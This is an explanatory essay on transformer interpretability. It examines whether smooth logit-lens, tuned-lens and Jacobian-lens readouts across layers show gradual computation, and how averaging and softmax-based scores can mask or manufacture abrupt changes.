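# Do smooth layer-by-layer predictions show that a transformer computes gradually?

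## What does a lens read from a transformer's middle layers, and what do its curves look like?

A transformer is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and nearly every large language model is one. It consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen, that process the text in order from bottom to top. Only the top layer has to produce a prediction, but since 2020 researchers have also decoded the lower layers into words. These words usually sharpen gradually from layer to layer, starting as noise, then becoming roughly the right kind of word, and finally the answer. The decoding method can make abrupt changes in the network look gradual, or the reverse, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that each layer makes a small correction to one running guess.

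### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's *embedding*. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers, each of which outputs a vector of the same length.

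Every layer has two parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector at "plays" can come to depend on "Miles Davis". The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

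h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and h″ is the vector that leaves it. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before either part of the layer processes it. The *residual stream* is the vector that runs through the whole stack, with each layer adding a contribution to it.

At the top, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, the token's *logit*. The *softmax* function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

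prediction = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

where h_L is the residual stream after the last of the L layers.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) represents a transformer's internal states as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers, each cell holds 2,560 numbers. A *lens* is any method that turns a cell into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. This distribution is the cell's *readout*, and the readouts in a column, from the first layer to the last, form a *trajectory*.

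### Three ways to decode a middle layer

The simplest lens takes the final step of the model and applies it early. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced it as the *logit lens*:

logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. There is nothing to train. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final vector equals h_ℓ plus whatever the later layers add, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens amounts to setting all those later additions to zero. Its readout is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ.

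This works only if layer ℓ stores its information in the same coordinates that the unembedding matrix uses, and the architecture does not guarantee that. nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer begins by rotating the vector it receives. The rotation preserves all the information, but multiplying the middle layers' vectors by the unembedding matrix no longer gives sensible results. The changes in real models are milder; according to the documentation of the Tuned Lens software, the vectors may rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next.

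Belrose and colleagues built the *tuned lens* to undo such changes. It inserts an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, with a separate map for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the final layer, and the constant b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Training starts from a map that changes nothing and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the readout at layer ℓ as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. It runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, while the language model stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues preferred this target to the true next word because it does not reward the lens for learning more about the text than the model has learned. The target also pulls every layer's readout towards the final answer, so it may be a source of smoothness.

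The newest of the three is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed at Anthropic. It has the same form, with a measured matrix in place of a trained one:

J-lens = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

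The derivative in the second line is a Jacobian, a table whose entries each show how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the layer-ℓ vector changes slightly. On a single prompt, this table mixes a vector's general effect with the model's particular use of it there, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens. They never adjust J_ℓ to match the model's predictions. Because the average includes every later position t′, a word at the top of the J-lens is one that the vector tends to make the model produce, either as the next token or later in the text.

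Both of these lenses reduce to the logit lens when A_ℓ or J_ℓ is the identity matrix (and b_ℓ is zero), because the extra step then does nothing.

### One prompt at several depths

Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from a university course on interpretability, applies the logit lens to the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Decoded at successive depths, the last position gives "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet". The page describes this as a correct answer that emerges gradually. In one sense it does, since each new word is closer in meaning to "trumpet" than the one before, but the top word itself changes abruptly three times.

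The trajectory also depends on the lens, so the same residual stream can suggest different accounts of how the model reached its answer. Gurnee and colleagues applied all three lenses to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is Mars. They number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" at best ranked lower.

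### How to score a trajectory

A curve needs a number for each layer. The crudest is *top-1 agreement*, which is whether the readout's most probable token is also the model's final choice. It is yes or no for a single token and a percentage over many. The *rank* of the final choice in the readout shows progress that top-1 agreement misses, such as a move from 5,000th place to third.

*KL divergence* takes the whole distribution into account. If p is the model's final distribution and q the readout, then

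KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂ (p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that p favours. Suppose the final layer puts all its probability on "trumpet". The formula then reduces to −log₂ q(trumpet), which is 4 bits if the lens gives "trumpet" a probability of one sixteenth, and 1 bit if it gives one half. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because exchanging p and q changes the result.

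These three scores compare a readout with the model's own output. *Perplexity* instead measures how much probability the readout gave, on average, to the token that came next in the text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### The curves of 2020 and 2023

nostalgebraist ran the logit lens on the largest GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The early readouts were often wrong in sensible ways. After "GPT-3, an aut" the lens gave "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive", the rest of "autoregressive". After "model with 175" it gave "million", and later a comma; the true continuation, "billion", never won. Measured by rank, the final choice had usually come close to the top by the middle of the network. Measured by KL divergence, the readouts made one large jump at the very first layer, where they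 stopped resembling the input token, and from there moved smoothly towards the final distribution. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 forms "a pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle and spends the remaining layers refining it.

The same post contains cases that do not fit, so predictions that arrive late and fairly suddenly have been on record from the beginning. One prompt explains what some people mean by "plasma" and then begins a second sentence with the same words, so the obvious continuation is "plasma" again. GPT-2 gets it right, but the word ranks poorly in the readout until the very last layers, where it reaches the top. In another test, on text that repeats itself exactly, the pattern showed up only in the upper half of the network, even after several rounds of repetition.

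nostalgebraist also offered a reason why the model itself might be smooth. Each layer adds to its input, so it is easy for a layer to leave most of the vector as it was. And training commonly includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which makes it cheaper to spread a change over many layers. Roughly, four layers that each contribute a quarter of a change incur a cost of 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, where a single layer making the whole change would incur a cost of 1. If this is right, the smoothness belongs to the computation. But the argument predicts that the early layers should still look like the input and shade over slowly into the output, whereas the plots showed the input vanishing at once. nostalgebraist said openly that the explanation did not account for this.

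The choice of score explained part of that puzzle. A commenter, Gurkenglas, noted that KL divergence is not a distance, so a plot of divergence from the output cannot show how far the readouts have moved from the input. nostalgebraist then used the same model and lens to plot divergence from the input instead. The jump after the first step, which had been the most dramatic discontinuity in the original post, was still fast but far smaller. Many input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, and the first "plasma" in the passage stayed especially visible.

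The logit lens works less well on some other models than on GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracts little from GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, and tried to fix this by keeping the model's last layer inside the lens. This helped only partly, as Belrose and colleagues show that GPT-Neo-2.7B still yields nothing interpretable before layer 21. They also found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models of the period, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers is often the input token, which it almost never returned on GPT-2.

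Logit-lens readouts can be systematically biased even when they look reasonable. Belrose and colleagues averaged each vocabulary token's probability over a large body of text, once for the logit lens and once for the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differ by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. The same comparison between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model from the same family about 75 times larger, gives 0.0068 bits. A logit-lens curve can therefore fall because the lens's bias toward certain words fades with depth, even if the model has extracted no new information from the text.

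The tuned lens removed most of this trouble, and its curves are the clearest evidence for smoothness. Belrose and colleagues tested it on models of up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens of evaluation text for each. Its perplexity was well below the logit lens's and varied less between independently trained models. From layer to layer, its predictions strongly tended to converge smoothly on the final distribution, with perplexity falling at each successive layer. Belrose and colleagues saw this as consistent with a view they call *iterative inference*, in which every layer incrementally updates a latent prediction of the next token.

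### Smooth in the model, or smooth in the readout?

The curves vary among later models. When Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B, the readouts began to approach the final prediction only around the middle of the network. From there, the KL divergence between the two dropped, and the overlap between their five most probable tokens rose sharply. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compared the logit lens with a trained affine lens on Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo2 32B. At layer 1, the trained lens already ranked the model's final predicted token first at about 20 percent of positions, and this share rose continuously with depth. The logit lens almost never ranked that token first until the last stretch of layers.

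Both lenses decoded the same vectors, so the difference between a long, even climb and a late, steep one comes from the lenses. This makes it hard to infer the model's computation from the curve. nostalgebraist's imaginary rotating model also illustrates this difficulty, since it performs the same computation as GPT-2 but its logit-lens curve would look nothing like GPT-2's.

A lens can also read a word that the model doesn't use. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the last position, the J-lens read "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" after that, which looks like a two-step inference. When they swapped Texas for California in the residual stream at layer 21 of the earlier token "Dallas", the model's answer changed from "Austin" (92 percent probability) to "Sacramento" (89 percent). The model did infer the capital from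 the state, but it used the state at that earlier token and layer. Across a larger set of such questions, they found that the model does not use the state or country that a lens can read at the answer position.

Descriptions of the logit lens still present properties of the readout as properties of the model. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents an interpretability tool for non-experts, introduces the lens with the sentence "A transformer builds its prediction gradually", and a paragraph later warns that the lens does not show what the model uses internally. That limitation may well undermine the claim. A smooth curve could arise because many layers each improve the same provisional answer slightly, or because the lens, the score and the averaging blur a few decisive operations, each at a particular depth. A jump in the curve may also come from the readout rather than the transformer's computation,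 as the shrinking discontinuity in GPT-2 showed.

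## What would it mean for the computation to be gradual or discrete?

Calling a transformer's computation gradual can mean at least three things, and it is easy to see a smooth trajectory and assume all of them:

- Small steps: each layer changes the residual stream only a little.
- Refinement: each layer does the same kind of work, taking a provisional answer and making it slightly better.
- No decisive layer: the answer does not hinge on what any one layer does.

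The debate about gradual computation mostly concerns refinement. The opposite of refinement is discrete computation, in which the answer depends on a few distinct operations, each done at a particular layer or narrow band of layers. Small steps are the easiest of the three to demonstrate, but they do little to settle the debate because the architecture produces them almost regardless of what the layers do.

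### Why small steps come for free

A layer adds an update u to the vector h. Suppose u is r times as long as h, with r below 1. The new vector then ends somewhere on a sphere of radius r|h| around the tip of h. The line from the origin that strays furthest from h is the one that just touches this sphere, and it forms a right triangle whose longest side is |h| and whose short side is r|h|. Hence

largest possible angle between h and h + u = arcsin(r)

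For r = 0.1, the angle between the two vectors is at most about 5.7 degrees, so their cosine similarity (the cosine of that angle, which is 1 when they point the same way) is at least 0.995. This bound holds whether the layer computed the answer or added noise.

The ratio r also tends to shrink with depth. The residual stream accumulates the updates from earlier layers, but each layer normalizes its input, so its own update does not automatically grow with the stream. If all updates had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, the sum of k updates would be √k times as long as one update, and the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the next update would be √(k/(k+1)). At k = 50, this is 0.99. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on faster inference, reports about the same value for consecutive layers of OPT-175B, a large Meta model, from the second layer on. Layers with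 unrelated updates could therefore produce similarity this high.

Adding an update to h does not guarantee a small step, because an update longer than h can turn h by any amount. When *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) fed random tokens to GPT-2, the vector grew almost elevenfold in the first layer and ended up nearly perpendicular to its original direction. Small steps can also add up to a large change, as sixteen turns of 5.7 degrees in the same plane make about a right angle. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) found transformers in which the vectors at neighbouring layers are similar but those at distant layers are almost orthogonal.

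A small step can even reverse the answer. Suppose a vector has length 10 and the two candidate tokens are "trumpet" and "piano". The margin between their logits depends only on the vector's component along the difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. If that difference has length 4 and the component is −0.5, the margin is −2, and "trumpet" has a probability of 12 percent, assuming all other tokens have negligible probability. An update of length 1 along this direction moves the component to +0.5, the margin to +2 and the probability to 88 percent. This update turns the vector by 5.7 degrees and leaves its length unchanged.

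Something similar happens in trained image classifiers. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) examined borderline images, whose classification would become correct or incorrect if the probability changed by less than 10 percent. Near the top of a 110-layer network, overall accuracy barely changed from one block of layers to the next, but the next block still corrected a significant share of these images.

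It is therefore risky to infer from a small change in the vector that a layer does little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) makes this inference when it classifies layers as "idle" because their cosine similarity with the preceding layer exceeds 0.95. At that threshold the angle is 18 degrees, which requires an update at least 31 percent as long as the vector itself, and an update of that size could easily carry out a decisive operation.

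### The case for refinement

The idea of refinement is older than the logit lens and comes from research on residual networks, the image classifiers that popularized adding each layer's output to its input. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued against the common picture in which every layer builds a new, more abstract description of the image. They proposed that a group of successive layers works on one description. The first layer in the group makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the rest improve it without changing what the feature stands for. They called this preserving "feature identity" and gave it a precise condition:

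average of (a_k − A) = 0

Here a_k is the value of a feature after layer k of the group, and A is the value it converges to. The early estimates may be noisy, but they should not be consistently too high or too low. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. The average error stayed near zero in three of its four groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block in each group. In the last group, the estimates were too low on average. The borders between groups are visible in these networks because the size of the representation changes there. A transformer has the same width throughout, so its architecture doesn't show where it would stop refining one description and start building another.

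Jastrzębski and colleagues added a reason why training should produce refinement. Write loss(h) for the error that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to an intermediate vector h, which is the same shortcut that the logit lens takes. If each update F_j is small, the final loss is approximately

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_i) + Σ_j F_j(h_j) · ∂loss/∂h_j

where the sum runs over the layers after h_i. The derivative points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an update that points even partly the other way makes its term negative. Training reduces the left side and therefore encourages every layer to move the vector downhill. This tendency is the core of the *iterative inference hypothesis*.

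However, the formula constrains only the total. Twenty equal terms and one large term with nineteen near zero can add up to the same reduction in loss, but only the first case is refinement. The approximation also fails when updates are large. In some of the networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues trained, the first blocks changed the vector by up to twice its length. They concluded that the lower blocks of a network mostly learn new representations, while the higher blocks refine them.

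Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on a transformer, Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time, so the updates do tend to point in a direction that lowers the loss. The cosine never exceeded 0.05 in size, but that is far more than chance would produce among vectors with more than eight million entries, where random pairs rarely reach even 0.0006. Even at 0.05, only 0.25 percent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest may contribute to the answer indirectly, for instance by preparing information for a later layer, but the loss argument does not cover it.

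### The case for circuits

The main alternative is the *circuit hypothesis*. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes it as the claim that small subnetworks, called circuits, carry out most of a model's capabilities. The paper tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour on its own, whether the behaviour is localized in it, and whether it is free of superfluous parts. Circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model came close to this ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

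The standard example is the induction head, which continues a repeated phrase. Suppose "Miles Davis" occurs early in a text and "Miles" appears again later. An attention head in a lower layer has recorded, at the position of "Davis", that "Miles" came before it. A head in a higher layer finds this record and copies "Davis" into the prediction. The lower head supplies information for locating "Davis", not an early estimate of it at the final position, so the prediction may not improve at all until the higher head uses that information.

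Many researchers accept both hypotheses. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, calls the hypotheses "non-competing". *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes depth as a series of refinements to a shared state, cites induction heads as an example of how that state evolves, and then reapplies some layers to add refinement steps. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose four overlapping stages, some of which build features while others turn them into predictions. They present these stages as aggregate patterns and expect particular kinds of token to be processed in more individual ways.

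Iterative inference and the circuit hypothesis are compatible as general descriptions. Iterative inference describes how a layer usually changes the current prediction, while the circuit hypothesis describes which components a particular behaviour needs. A layer can carry out one step of a circuit on a given prompt and still slightly reduce the loss when averaged over millions of tokens. The two conflict when we ask whether many layers each improved a single answer or one layer determined it.

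Some answers fit neither description. A 2026 analysis on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, splits one prediction into the contributions of three paths through a model. The model predicts "E", but the direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" wins because all three paths score it fairly highly. There is no decisive step, and no provisional "E" for successive layers to refine.

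### Two models with the same curve

A constructed example shows why a lens curve cannot establish whether a model computes gradually. Two models must choose between "trumpet" and "piano" after a prompt about Miles Davis. In both, an early layer has stored the musician's name in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. At that point, the margin between the two logits is zero and six layers remain.

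In Model A, each of the six layers reads the stored name. It adds 1 to the margin if the name belongs to a trumpeter and subtracts 1 if it belongs to a pianist.

In Model B, a single layer derives the instrument from the name before the six layers run. It writes the result, +6 for trumpet or −6 for piano, along a second direction that the unembedding matrix ignores. Each of the six layers then copies a sixth of that number into the margin without using the name.

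If normalization is left aside, the logit lens returns the same distribution for both models at every layer, so no choice of score can separate their curves. An intervention can. Suppose that after the second of the six layers an experimenter replaces the stored name with that of the pianist Bill Evans. The margins then develop as follows:

| Layers completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
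| Either model, undisturbed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model A, name replaced after layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Model B, name replaced after layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Model A switches to "piano" because it was still computing the answer. Model B had finished computing before the curve began to rise, so the rise reflects the transfer of a completed result rather than growing confidence. Removing one of the six layers would not have revealed this difference, since it leaves a margin of 5 in either model.

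A tuned lens might do better than the logit lens on Model B, because its affine map could learn to read the hidden direction. But Model B could also keep its result at an earlier token and use attention to copy a sixth of it to the final position in each layer. Then no lens at the final position, trained or not, could read the answer before it arrived. This design is plausible because the weight-decay argument in *interpreting GPT* gives a reason to spread a change over many layers, whether the model is computing an answer or writing out a finished one.

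A gradual computation can also produce an abrupt change in the layer-by-layer predictions. If six layers each add 1 to a direction that the logit lens does not read, and a seventh copies the total into the margin, the logit lens shows a margin of 0 through the first six layers and 6 after the seventh, even though the first six contributed equally.

In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) fitted a linear regression at each layer to predict the next token from the vector, and measured the share of the variance left unexplained. This share falls by a nearly constant factor per layer in many models, including Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. He and Su conclude that each layer contributes equally to the prediction, an inference that Model B should discourage. They measured how well a linear fit can predict the token from each layer's vector, which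 need not match where the model computed it. The regression also predicts the token's index number in the vocabulary, and related words such as "trumpet" and "piano" can have numbers thousands apart. The effect can also be small. For GPT-1 the factor is about 0.993, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7 percent over the model's twelve layers.

### Would one lens for every layer prove refinement?

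In the forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine criticized the theory that GPT models learn from examples in a prompt by running an optimization procedure across their layers. A commenter asked whether the logit lens and tuned lens were at least some evidence that the models update a prediction iteratively.

Blaine replied that accuracy should rise with depth in any network, because each layer uses the previous layer's features to compute more useful ones. The image classifier Inception detects lines, then curves, circles, and finally eyes and faces, and it is easier to name the object from faces than from lines. Predictions made with a separate lens for each layer would therefore improve steadily there too, although no layer refines a guess about the object. Alain (2016) had already observed this pattern in *Understanding intermediate layers using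 linear classifier probes*. Linear classifiers trained on each layer improved monotonically with depth in both Inception v3, which lacks residual connections, and a residual network.

Blaine proposed a stricter test. If the same lens worked at every layer, that would show that the layers update one consistent representation of the prediction. Belrose and colleagues had published relevant data for Pythia 12B, measuring how much a lens's error grew when they applied it to a layer it wasn't trained for. This transfer penalty was low for nearby layers and tended to grow with distance. Blaine found it small enough to be suggestive but too far from zero to be convincing. The commenter agreed that the evidence was only suggestive, though stronger than it would be for image models, whose lenses would presumably transfer badly. The commenter also suggested that lenses might transfer because a residual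 network carries most of the information along unchanged, so a lens would still work at the next layer anyway.

That explanation weakens the transfer evidence considerably, because it requires only small steps. Belrose and colleagues' data are consistent with it. The more similar the statistics of the vectors at two layers, the lower the penalty tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that, in their tabular models, classifiers trained on an early layer worked better on later layers than classifiers trained on later layers worked on early ones. This asymmetry also fits the explanation, and they attribute it to later layers keeping the old features while adding new ones.

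Even perfect transfer between layers would not settle whether the model computes gradually. The logit lens already applies the same readout to every layer, and it reads Model A and Model B equally well at each one. Passing Blaine's test would show that the layers hold a provisional answer in a common format, but finding out whether they are still computing that answer requires an intervention, such as replacing the musician's name.

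## Can averaging or the choice of score hide sudden changes?

For most published lens curves, researchers reduce each readout to one number, such as a KL divergence, and then average that number over thousands or millions of tokens. Averaging can smooth out jumps that happen in individual tokens, and some scores make a gradual change look sudden.

### A thousand jumps can add up to a ramp

Suppose a model has twelve layers and, for each of 1,000 tokens, the readout gives the right answer a probability of zero before some layer and one from that layer on. If the switch is equally likely at any of the twelve layers, about 83 tokens switch at each. The average probability is about 8 percent after the first layer, 50 percent after the sixth and 100 percent after the twelfth. Plotted by layer, the average rises in a nearly straight line, even though each token's probability jumps at a single layer.

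Now take 1,000 other tokens, for which the probability of the right answer rises by one twelfth at every layer. Their average is the same ramp, but the spread around it differs. After six layers, the probability is zero for about 500 of the jumping tokens and one for the other 500, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.5. For the gradual tokens, every probability is 0.5, so the standard deviation is zero. A histogram of the probabilities at a middle layer would therefore separate the two cases.

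Language models show this effect during training. Their average loss falls smoothly, roughly following a power law. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, broke this average down into individual tokens, using more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed on a high plateau, then dropped within a short interval to a lower one. A given token's loss dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so the drops were not noise. The researchers closely reproduced the average curve from one shared drop shape and the distribution of drop times. This shows that a very regular average can consist of sudden changes, but the study measured changes over training time, so it is not evidence about layers.

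Neuroscientists have argued for years about the same ambiguity. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of many neurons in its parietal cortex ramps up or down. The usual explanation is that these neurons accumulate evidence. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) pointed out that the ramp appears only after averaging over trials, and that sudden steps at different times in different trials would also produce it. They fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to 40 neurons. Both reproduced the averages acceptably, with the ramping model explaining 78 percent of the variance and the stepping model 94 percent. The stepping model fit the individual spike trains better for 31 of the 40 neurons.

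In a published comment on the stepping paper, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that the ramping model had to start its ramp at a fixed time, while the stepping model could place its step anywhere. A short ramp at an unpredictable moment would therefore count as a step. Latimer and colleagues maintained in their *Response to Comment* (2016) that stepping still described most of the neurons better. In *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking*, Zoltowski (2019) found that a nonlinear ramping model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model, and that the two models may be less distinct than their names suggest. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) avoided averaging over trials by recording up to 203 neurons at once. On single decisions, the combined signal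 wandered as noisy accumulation predicts.

Researchers who study transformers are in a better position because they can read every entry of the residual stream exactly for a single token. They can plot individual tokens rather than averages, but they still have to choose a score.

### Where GPT-2 first gets a token right

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives a partial breakdown by token for GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, numbered here from 0 to 11. It applies the tuned lens to 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text and records the first layer at which the readout's top token was the actual next token. The table also gives the share of tokens that each layer's lens predicted correctly, whether or not an earlier layer's lens had done so.

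| Layer | First correct here (tuned lens) | Correct here (tuned lens) | Correct here (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 6.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 10.7% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 12.6% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| 6 | 3.4% | 19.0% | 10.8% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 24.6% | 17.0% |
| 8 | 6.0% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
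| 9 | 5.9% | 34.9% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 37.3% | 34.4% |
| 11 | 3.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Never | 53.0% | – | – |

No more than 6.2 percent of the tokens become correct at any one layer, so the steady climb in accuracy comes from different tokens becoming correct at different depths. In Balogh's examples, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" at layer 0, "moon" overtakes "planet" at layer 10, and in a sentence about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at layer 11.

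These figures resemble those for the 1,000 jumping tokens, but they don't show that individual tokens jump. A readout's top token is either correct or not, so every token that is ever correct has exactly one first-correct layer, whether its margin over its strongest rival rises from −6 to +6 or only from −0.1 to +0.1. Tokens that all improve gradually from different starting points could produce the same table.

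Balogh labels the column "first lock-in", but many of the tokens it counts do not stay correct. About 47 percent of tokens are correct at some layer and only 39 percent at the last, so roughly one in six of those that were ever correct end up wrong. Even at layer 11, 3.0 percent of tokens become correct for the first time while accuracy rises by only 1.7 points, so at least 1.3 percent of tokens go from correct to wrong there.

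A stricter measure is the *commitment layer*, the layer from which the readout's top token stays the same to the end:

commitment layer = smallest ℓ such that top(ℓ′) = top(L) for every layer ℓ′ from ℓ to L

where top(ℓ) is the most probable token in the readout at layer ℓ, and L is the last layer. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured it with the logit lens in six open models, under the name "settling layer". The share of tokens that commit in the last quarter of the network ranges from 33 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Some of that gap may come from the text rather than the models. Each model continued the prompts by always choosing its most probable token, and in one run of 2,048 tokens Llama fell into a loop with only 45 distinct tokens. Such repetition is probably easy to predict early.

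The commitment layer is still a threshold measure. It gives the depth at which the final choice last took the lead, but not how quickly that lead grew. If two nearly tied tokens briefly swap places at a late layer, the commitment layer can move almost to the top of the network.

### A steady margin can look like a jump

The opposite error arises even with a single token. Suppose a model must choose between "trumpet" and "piano", every other token has negligible probability, and the margin in favour of "trumpet" rises by exactly 1 at each of twelve layers, from −6 to +6. With two candidates, the softmax turns a margin m into a probability of

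p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The common scores then develop as follows:

| Layers completed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of "trumpet" | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| KL divergence from the final output (bits) | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rank of "trumpet" | 2 | 2 | 2 | tie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
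| Top-1 agreement | no | no | no | tie | yes | yes | yes |

Every layer contributes the same amount before the softmax, but the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 in the middle four layers, so a third of the network appears to account for three quarters of the change. This looks like a decision on a plot because the softmax compresses differences at both ends of the scale and stretches them in the middle.

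KL divergence, by contrast, falls almost linearly, by about 1.4 bits per layer, while "trumpet" is far behind, and flattens once "trumpet" leads. By layer 4 it has fallen by two thirds, although "piano" is still the clear favourite. A KL curve therefore mostly reflects how early layers reduce the error while the top prediction is still wrong, and barely shows the later growth in confidence.

Top-1 agreement reduces the whole trajectory to a single switch. Rank does the same here, but behaves less predictably with a full vocabulary. Thousands of tokens may have almost equal logits in an early readout, so a slight increase in the answer's logit can move it past most of them. Near the top of the ranking, few tokens are left to pass, and the answer can stay in second place for many layers while the margin steadily closes. The margin itself avoids these distortions, but plotting it requires choosing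 the rival token in advance.

The softmax cannot explain why the loss first stayed on a plateau in Wang and colleagues' result. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so if the token's margin rose steadily, the loss would start falling at once.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) encountered the softmax effect in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned five models on ten sentences in which the right word has a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". A score based on the output probabilities sometimes jumped within a single training step, like a phase transition in physics. To test whether a sudden reorganization of the token embeddings caused the jumps, they froze the embedding matrix, and jumps still occurred on several sentences. They conclude that the discontinuity lies entirely in the softmax readout. In their account, the gap between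 the two logits grows slowly, and the probabilities barely change until the gap reaches the range where the softmax is steep. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the freezing test supports, because other weights were still changing and could have moved the final hidden state abruptly.

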